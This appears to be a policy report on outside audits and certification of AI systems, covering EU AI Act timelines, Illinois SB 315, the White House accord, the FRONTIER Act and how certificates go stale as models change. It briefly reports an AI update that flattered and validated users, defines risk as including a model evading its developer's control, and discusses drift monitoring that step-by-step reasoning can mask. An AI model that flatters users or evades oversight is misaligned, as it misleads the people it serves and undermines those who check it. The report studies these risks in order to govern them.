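The model that Ostrel rents comes under a separate chapter of the Act, and that chapter has applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Notified bodies have no role under this chapter, and the models don't carry a CE mark.

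Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Signatories with systemic-risk models commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test those models, as well as running their own tests. A signatory can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe, on the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

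Each exception is sensible on its own. Testing every minor release from scratch would waste scarce experts' time, and a company can't hire evaluators if none exist. But the company makes the first judgement on whether an exception applies, and it also picks the evaluator. The evaluator needs no accreditation and issues no certificate.

The Code also carries less legal weight than a harmonised standard, because only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity. The Commission nonetheless presents the Code as a comparable compliance tool, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models.

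The AI Office, part of the Commission, is the supervisor. It can demand information, evaluate models itself or through independent experts and, since August 2026, seek fines. The July 2026 amendments also put it in charge of many AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. They added AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, which already undergo independent audits under the Digital Services Act. For all these systems, the Office can inspect premises, order access and appoint outside auditors. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply.

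If one of these systems needs third-party assessment, the AI Office is responsible for arranging it. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays. This is a promising way to stop companies from shopping for a lenient assessor. But it will rarely matter for companies that build on their own models, since the AI Office's remit there excludes AI in regulated products, which leaves little besides biometric systems.

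A chatbot, coding assistant or image generator can therefore normally enter the European market without review by a notified body. The AI Office would not supervise Ostrel's refund agent either, because Ostrel rents its model from an unrelated company. A national authority would supervise the agent, but would probably examine it only after something had gone wrong.

### Why legislators postponed the rules

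The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and gave embedded systems an extra year, until 2 August 2028. The deferral does not extend to the Act's transparency duties, most of which have applied since August 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026).

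The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the postponement in the regulation's preamble. First, the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. Second, starting on time would have made compliance cost more than legislators had expected. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

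These reasons are stronger for some systems than for others. Without harmonised standards or common specifications, a notified body must assess every stand-alone biometric system, and manufacturers of products with embedded AI lose the option of assessing those products themselves. Late standards therefore create more work for notified bodies, which were also delayed. If the original date had been kept, some companies might have been legally required to obtain a certificate when no notified body was available to issue one.

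Ostrel's applicant-ranking tool did not need a notified body, and Annex VI doesn't require harmonised standards, so Ostrel could have assessed the tool directly against the text of the Act. It would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and 27 national authorities might have disagreed with the guess. This uncertainty is a problem, particularly for a small company, but it is a weaker reason to wait than the absence of any assessor.

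The Commission originally proposed that the rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, or twelve months after for embedded systems, with the present dates as the latest possible. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, asked for fixed dates instead, and the final regulation adopted them. Fixed dates give companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start early if the standards are ready early. If the standards are late again, the rules will start without them unless legislators intervene again.

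Systems already on the market when the rules start need to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If Ostrel sells its first applicant-ranking tool in November 2027, it can continue selling the same design without any conformity assessment. A lift controller could keep this exemption for many years, but Ostrel changes models every three months. It may soon lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant design change, which gives Ostrel an incentive to say that it doesn't.

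### Late standards and missing assessors

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one. In October 2025 they adopted an emergency measure, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). It lets them publish a standard without a formal vote if the public consultation on the draft, the Enquiry, has a positive outcome. This saves time, but comments from the consultation then have to wait for the next version, so a standard may be published with gaps that commenters have already found.

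One standard, EN 18286, has completed the process. It sets out how a provider of AI systems should run its quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. More than three years after the request, Europe has a harmonised standard for how a company manages its AI, which is also the subject of ISO/IEC 42001.

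Even with EN 18286, a notified body must still assess Ostrel's voice agent. EN 18286 covers quality management, which comes under a different section of the Act from the requirements on the system itself, such as accuracy and human oversight. To qualify for self-assessment, Ostrel would need standards for those system requirements, and they are still being developed. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for consultation as a draft in May 2026. So did the cybersecurity standard, which is due to be published on 12 January 2027, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. Even if that date holds, the Commission must review the text before it has any legal effect. Companies would then have less than eleven months to apply it before the stand-alone rules start.

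Assessment bodies already designated under a product law, such as the one for medical devices, may assess high-risk AI in the products it covers for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if a national authority has already checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on the last day leaves its authority about six months to decide before the rules for AI embedded in products start, and manufacturers will want their certificates well before then. Many of these bodies are also short of capacity for their existing medical-device work.

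This stopgap covers only AI in products covered by existing laws, so stand-alone biometric systems don't have it, even though their rules start eight months earlier. By December 2027, member states have to designate bodies for these systems under the AI Act itself, and those bodies have to recruit staff and assess their first systems.

### The critics

Consumer and civil society groups objected to the postponement from the start. Niestadt reports that BEUC, the European consumer organisation, thought the proposals went far beyond the "targeted modification" the Commission had promised, and named the delay among its concerns. Non-governmental organisations disputed the need to change the timetable at all. The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying the amendments were technical. That reason is hard to accept, because the change leaves job applicants and borrowers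 without these protections for another sixteen months.

The critics did win a concession on registration. Providers can decide that a system in one of the eight areas is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to stop requiring them to enter such systems in a public EU database. In February 2026 civil society groups called for the requirement to stay, and the final regulation keeps it in a shorter form, so outsiders can still see which providers have made that decision.

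Other critics thought the Omnibus changed too little. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. Raposo and BEUC would want quite different laws, but neither has much reason to expect the delay to improve this one.

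The people who write the standards have also come under scrutiny. On 27 November 2026, the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission requests the standards and decides whether they take legal effect.

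CEN and CENELEC can reply that their consultations are open to all stakeholders. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, which represents consumers in standard-setting, took part in the work on EN 18286 from the beginning and says the standard means stronger safeguards for consumers. But the standards still to come will matter more to the public. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and legislators left it largely to a technical committee to work out how many job applicants a system may wrongly reject under that requirement.

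## What do American laws and pledges require of outside auditors?

American lawmakers have focused on the general-purpose models that European notified bodies don't check, and on the frontier developers that train them. Halvern, another invented company, is the developer that rents its model to Ostrel. So far only Illinois will require Halvern to hire an outside auditor. California and New York rely on what developers publish and report. Six companies have made voluntary promises to the White House, and a bill in Congress would require audits nationwide.

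The state laws and the bill deal with catastrophic risk, so they would not address the retailer's worry about false refunds. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A hospital chatbot could give hundreds of patients the wrong dose, one at a time, without meeting this definition.

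### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Its audit requirement applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. These companies and their affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year. Halvern, with revenue of $1 billion, meets both tests, while Ostrel meets neither because it has never trained a frontier model.

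From 1 January 2028, Halvern must publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. The framework describes the company's approach to ten matters, including which capabilities would make a model dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it prevents theft of the model and how it manages risks from using the model internally. Halvern must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, and normally send the state a summary of internal-use risks every three months.

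Once a year, an outside auditor examines whether Halvern has done all this. The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has put senior people in charge and given them enough authority. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section of the Act, so on a strict reading, the auditor need not check whether Halvern reported its incidents on time.

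Halvern chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, but doesn't need a licence or accreditation. A large accounting firm that had hired a few specialists could probably qualify, as could a small research group. Both would have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but no equally established standards exist yet for frontier safety.

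Illinois lawmakers amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications and the audit's contents after Anthropic, the group Secure AI and others raised concerns, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Even so, the Act doesn't forbid auditors from examining a framework they helped write. It only requires the audit report to disclose conflicts of interest.

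The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything Halvern publishes under the Act. Halvern may require the auditor to read sensitive documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, Halvern must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions. Officials who ask to see the report also get a redacted version, so they will find it hard to tell whether Halvern blacked out a paragraph to protect a trade secret or to hide an embarrassing finding.

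Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Halvern could face a penalty for skipping the audit, making a misleading statement about its risks or failing to follow its own framework. But $1 million is 0.1% of its annual revenue, so the publicity might well deter it more than the fine.

### Keeping a promise and making a good one

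Suppose Halvern's framework promises that outside biologists will spend at least 200 hours before each release trying to get the model to help with a weapon. The auditor checks the contracts and timesheets and finds only 140 hours. That is a material deviation, and Halvern has to publish the finding.

The following year, Halvern rewrites the framework to promise "appropriate expert testing". It must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it writes that the old rule was too rigid. The biologists spend 20 hours on the next model. The auditor may find that Halvern has substantially complied, although the testing is much weaker than in the year it failed.

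SB 315 requires an audit of whether a company follows its framework, but not of whether the framework is good enough. The 200 hours may never have been enough to find the most dangerous answers. The auditor can comment on Halvern's internal controls and recommend better ways to comply, but the Act doesn't require an opinion on how much danger remains.

There is a good reason to audit only compliance: to judge whether a framework is adequate, an auditor has to know how much risk is tolerable and how well a given test measures it. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is little agreement even on what the key risks are and how they might arise. An auditor can check timesheets without settling these questions. Compliance audits also make it riskier for a company to announce strict safeguards and then quietly ignore them.

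Because the law penalises a company for breaking its own framework, the company's lawyers have a reason to remove every precise promise from it. Publishing each material change may restrain them a little, since journalists and researchers can compare versions. A public authority could do more by setting minimum requirements for all frameworks, but Illinois has not given any authority that task.

### California, New York and "trust but verify"

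SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main difference is the compulsory audit, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as having "no analog in California or New York law". Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the other two laws as generally requiring companies to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them, through documents such as transparency reports, governance frameworks and incident reports.

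If Halvern publishes in California that its biologists spent 200 hours on a model, it doesn't have to let an outside auditor check the timesheets. A false claim might be discovered through an employee or after an accident. Incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, and the legal threshold for reporting can be high. In Illinois, for instance, the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make it work) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury.

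The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers, led by Scott Singer, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting for better evidence could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. Frontier companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence behind those safeguards. It also gives public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims.

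Ziosi and the other writers call the law a critical first step but say California still needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first two are most of what a state would need to verify anything, so their report suggests that California is not yet well equipped to do so.

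Requiring disclosure before audits may still be reasonable. Disclosure takes little effort, and a state can require it before anyone has agreed on how to audit a frontier model. It also gives future auditors a set of public claims to check. Illinois has added a verifier to its disclosure rules, though a private one that the company selects.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred pledges to laws. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026,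 *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some in early December, which Stan lists from a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

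The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December for work that starts much later. The auditors are due to be hired a month before the standards they would presumably audit against are due. Some may advise on those standards in January and then audit against them in the spring.

The best-known published criticism of the accord comes from Avani Desai, head of the audit firm Schellman. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators working inside them, and might decide that using those evaluators fulfils the commitment.

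Schellman sells this kind of work. Desai recommends minimum qualifications for assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation. Desai also praises the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, whose first accredited auditor was Schellman. Such rules would probably bring the firm business and might exclude small research groups that compete with it. The criticism is still sound, because Illinois legislators covered competence, financial interests and fees in a single paragraph, and the signatories could have done at least as much.

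The accord's advantage is speed. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires any, and lawmakers could learn from the results before writing a federal statute. But the December commitments don't include publishing the auditors' findings, so lawmakers may not see them, and they don't include a penalty. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is "morally binding", which means that a company can leave at any time if it accepts the bad press.

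### A federal audit requirement

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in Congress on 23 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require an annual compliance audit in nearly the same words as the Illinois law, with some useful additions. Auditors could examine systems and talk to staff as well as read documents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were more specific, "appropriate expert testing" would no longer be enough for Halvern. The Under Secretary would also receive unredacted copies of documents that companies publish with redactions.

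The federal bill would cover a somewhat different group of companies than the Illinois audit requirement. It would require audits of companies with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up with few customers and a huge training budget could avoid the Illinois audit but not the federal one. An older company with revenue of $600 million a year and modest AI spending might face only the Illinois audit, even if it had trained a frontier model.

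The fines would be much larger, up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. If Halvern went 180 days without a required audit, it could owe $180 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

In exchange, states would lose most of their power in this area. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop them from imposing new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive reports and enforce the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* defends this as a uniform national standard that prevents a patchwork of state laws. That argument is fair for companies that face several similar laws at once. But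 the states have acted while Congress has not, and a weak or poorly enforced federal law would leave them unable to fill the gap.

In September OpenAI endorsed the audit requirement, the first time it had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports only "parts of" the bill. The endorsement is weak evidence of how demanding the audits would be, since a large developer could also benefit from having one law instead of several.

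In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step but too weak, arguing that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The bill would require Halvern to keep its audit reports for years, but an auditor can't reconstruct a release decision if nobody took notes at the meeting.

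The bill is a long way from becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed only its introduction and its referral to two House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced.

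### Licensed private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act would require more than a compliance audit from the largest companies. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. Halvern has spent $6 billion on AI, so it would need only the compliance audit.

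An applicant for a licence would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, how it would require corrections, and how it would update its methods as models change. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. The organisation could lose its licence if technology made its methods obsolete. It could also lose it if models it had verified proved not safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to act.

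The verifier would report at least every six months to the government and the company at the same time, so the company would have less opportunity to soften a finding before officials read it. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether they were enough. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

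This is the only American measure here that would require an outside body to judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. It would also let the government draw on private expertise while keeping the power to dismiss a poor verifier, a power nobody has over AIUC. But the verifier would have to apply a difficult standard, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

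Suppose a verifier expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits and thinks there is a 1% chance that it will cause $2 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $20 billion, so the model passes if the verifier simply compares expected values. At a 2% chance, the expected loss is $40 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate such a probability well enough to tell 1% from 2%, and many people would object to a 1% chance of a $2 trillion disaster whatever the benefits. The bill leaves a great deal to the Under Secretary's rules, which might make the test stricter or more precise.

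The bill would also give licensed verifiers near-total immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few firms would accept the work, since one lawsuit over a billion-dollar disaster could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes a financial reason to be careful, because a verifier would mainly risk losing its licence.

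The developer would still choose its verifier, and might look for the most lenient one with a licence. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a client, so the duty would never begin if no suitable organisation applied. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

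| Instrument | Binding? | What the auditor examines | Who may do it | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes; audits from 2028 | Compliance with the company's framework and the Act's disclosure duties | A competent third party with no financial interest in the company; no licence needed | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
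| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Yes | No compulsory audit | Not applicable | Companies publish frameworks and transparency reports | Civil fines |
| White House accord | No | Whether safety controls work | Undefined | Not among the December commitments | None |
| FRONTIER Act: annual audit | Not yet law | Compliance with the company's framework | Much as in Illinois | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
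| FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier | Not yet law | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate | An organisation licensed by the Under Secretary | Summary and redacted report within 30 days; full report to the government | Up to $1 million per violation per day; the verifier can lose its licence |

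## How quickly does an assessment go out of date?

An AIUC-1 certificate, a notified body's assessment and an Illinois audit each describe a system or a company as it was when somebody examined it. Some of what they describe lasts longer than the rest. Ostrel's rules on who may approve a large refund could stay the same for years, but its agent may behave differently as soon as an engineer edits its instructions.

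### What changes after the auditor leaves

At least six things that affect the agent's behaviour can change after an audit, and Ostrel controls only some of them.

| What changes | How it could happen to Ostrel's agent | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Halvern retrains the model and keeps its name | Halvern |
| System prompt (the standing instructions) | An engineer adds a line about late deliveries | Ostrel |
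| Tools | The agent gains the power to cancel orders | Ostrel or the retailer |
| Safeguards | Halvern loosens a filter that blocked too many honest shoppers | Halvern or Ostrel |
| Surrounding software | Halvern runs the model with cheaper, less precise arithmetic | Halvern or a hosting company |
| Users | Shoppers share a message that gets refunds | Neither company |

Segreto's *The Release Clock* (2026) counted flagship releases from seven large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and found 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 rate is about one release every eight days across the group, or one every eight weeks from the average developer. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) summarises a tracker of ten developers that shows an even shorter gap across its group. Ostrel rents from a single developer,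 so the eight-week figure is closer to its situation.

Customers can often put off a change by asking for a fixed version of a model instead of its general name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) found in *Silent Updates* that the name "deepseek-chat" had covered ten successive releases in 19 months. Of the nine providers they examined, five documented a fixed version that customers could request. But developers eventually retire old versions, and fixing the model's version doesn't prevent changes to the filters and other software around it. Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules apply mainly to the model, although many changes happen in that surrounding software.

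### Updates that changed behaviour

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in the company's automated tests, and the few users who tried it early liked it. Some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but the release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. It began to reverse the update four days after the rollout started, so an annual audit would almost certainly have missed the whole episode.

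A model's behaviour can also get worse when its weights haven't changed. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to the software around its models in Claude Code, its programming tool. It lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that made the model forget its earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to keep answers short. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction. A broader set of tests later included one on which the instruction reduced two models' performance by 3%. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reported that in August 2025 a faulty upgrade to the software that runs Claude Opus 4.1 degraded some of its answers for 56.5 hours, during which the model's version number stayed the same.

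*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, reports the largest reversal. In August 2025, the model that OpenAI offered to programmers as ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, the model offered under the same name showed roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, and a different team ran the August tests, so differences in method may explain part of the gap.

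That change was an improvement, but customers can't assume that newer models are safer. In *DelusionEval* (2026), the rate of delusional behaviour rose from 32% for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, then fell to 16% for GPT-5.4.

These cases came to light because somebody noticed something, so they don't show how common such changes are. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic search for changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses through which software reaches a model. Customers generally expect an endpoint to keep serving the same model. The researchers queried each endpoint every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 a year for each endpoint. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, while endpoints at Fireworks, a hosting company, averaged 2.2 a year. No provider confirmed a change,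 and the method can't show whether any of the suspected changes made a model less safe.

### How much of a certificate's life is accurate?

A simple model shows how these rates affect a certificate. Suppose that changes big enough to alter the auditor's conclusion arrive at random, at an average rate of *L* a year. The chance of getting through *t* years without one is exp(−*Lt*). If the auditor collects the evidence at the start of an audit that takes *d* years, the certificate has a chance of exp(−*Ld*) of being accurate on its first day. Averaged over the *T* years for which the certificate is valid, the chance that it still describes the running system is:

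exp(−*Ld*) × (1 − exp(−*LT*)) / (*LT*)

The figures below are illustrative rather than measured. The first four rows assume six changes a year, close to the rate Segreto gives for the average developer's flagship releases in early 2026.

| Material changes a year | Length of audit | Validity of certificate | Average chance that it is still accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 12 months | 6% |
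| 6 | 2 weeks | 12 months | 13% |
| 6 | 2 months | 3 months | 19% |
| 6 | 2 weeks | 3 months | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 12 months | 72% |

If a system changes six times a year and the audit takes two months, the certificate has only a 37% chance of being accurate on the day it is issued. Shortening either the audit or the certificate's validity period helps somewhat, but both must be shortened to bring the chance of accuracy close to 50%.

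The biggest omission is that many changes don't affect the conclusion. Ostrel makes about 54 changes a year, counting new models and new instructions, so a rate of six a year is right only if one in nine matters. If one in 54 did, the chance in the first row would rise from 6% to 54%. Nobody has measured the share of changes that matter for real products. The rate that Chauvin and colleagues found would give 58%, but it leaves out moves to a new model at a different endpoint and every change that Ostrel makes itself. It also includes changes that may have been harmless.

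Changes also cluster around big releases rather than arriving at random, so an auditor who starts just after one will do better than the formula suggests. Companies sometimes undo a change, as OpenAI did, which makes an old finding accurate again. A certificate also usually contains several findings, and a new tone of voice might invalidate one about flattery but not one about refund limits. But the formula leaves out new attacks, which can make a finding wrong even if the system hasn't changed.

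### Certificates that lapse by themselves

One remedy is live certification, the fullest form of the validity conditions that Brundage and colleagues propose. The company keeps a current record of the facts the certificate depends on and warns the auditor of changes in advance. After a material change, the certificate is downgraded until the auditor has reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amendment to its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

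Some conditions for Ostrel's agent would be easy to write. The certificate could name the model version, the list of tools and the $200 refund limit, and lapse if any of them changed. Writing a condition for the agent's instructions is harder. If any edit ended the certificate, it would rarely last a week, but if edits didn't count, the certificate wouldn't account for the part of the agent that changes most. It might be better to require each new set of instructions to pass the auditor's refund tests before the agent uses it with shoppers.

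Live certification is still a proposal for frontier AI, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on which changes should require a new review. AIUC-1's quarterly tests help, but they run on a fixed schedule, so a bad change could go untested for up to three months.

Abraham and Bucknall propose tying the response to the kind of change. A new dangerous capability, or a large shift in capabilities or in how often the model refuses requests, would require a full re-evaluation. Smaller but measurable drift across a large set of prompts would require the provider to update its documentation. A new system prompt, filter or tool would require only a logged disclosure within a fixed time, as would most of Ostrel's weekly edits.

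This is more precise than the EU's rule on substantial modification, which largely leaves a company to judge its own changes. But Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as examples, and warn that providers could learn to do well on the reference tests while their systems change in ways the tests don't measure. Rotating the tests or keeping some secret would help.

Ostrel needn't wait for a regulator to adopt any of this. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how a customer can run its own tests on a supplier's update and block it until it passes. This works well if Halvern offers the old and new versions side by side, but Ostrel can't block an update if Halvern replaces the old version overnight.

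### Monitoring between audits

Automated monitoring can detect unannounced changes to a model. A language model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next, and some providers disclose the highest of these. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x", asked for one fragment in reply and compared the probabilities over time. In experiments on small open models, this method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives.

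The method needs providers to disclose the probabilities, but only 23% of the endpoints reachable on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did so. It also can't distinguish a dangerous change from a switch to a new type of chip. It works best as a cheap way for auditors to decide when to run more expensive tests.

Those tests have to separate real drift from noise, because a model's answers vary from run to run even when the model hasn't changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) did this by first comparing a model with itself, which should show no difference. The method could then reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points in traits such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. An average across all traits could still hide a shift in one of them.

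Kaplan also found that step-by-step reasoning can hide drift. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice that was partly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers stayed about as good as those of a model trained on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the share of harmful advice grew. So a certificate based on tests with reasoning on may not apply if a company switches reasoning off to save money. The amount of reasoning should probably be a condition of the certificate's validity, although a short burst of reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift.

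Outside monitors also face a legal obstacle. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the terms of six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, or restrict competing uses broadly enough to discourage it. An auditor under contract can negotiate permission, but an independent researcher might lose access. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want legal protection for benchmarking in the public interest.

Tools for detecting change are much better developed than rules for acting on it. Before monitoring can support a certificate, someone has to decide which alarms should lead to its suspension, who investigates them and how quickly.

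### Approving changes in advance

American regulation of medical devices already provides for planned changes. When a manufacturer asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a device that contains AI, it can include a predetermined change control plan. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the intended modifications and how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and should assess their impact. One authorisation can then cover both the device and its future modifications, as the National Law Review explains, so the manufacturer can make the approved changes without a new marketing application (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device*, 2024). The current version of the guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control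 Plan* (2025).

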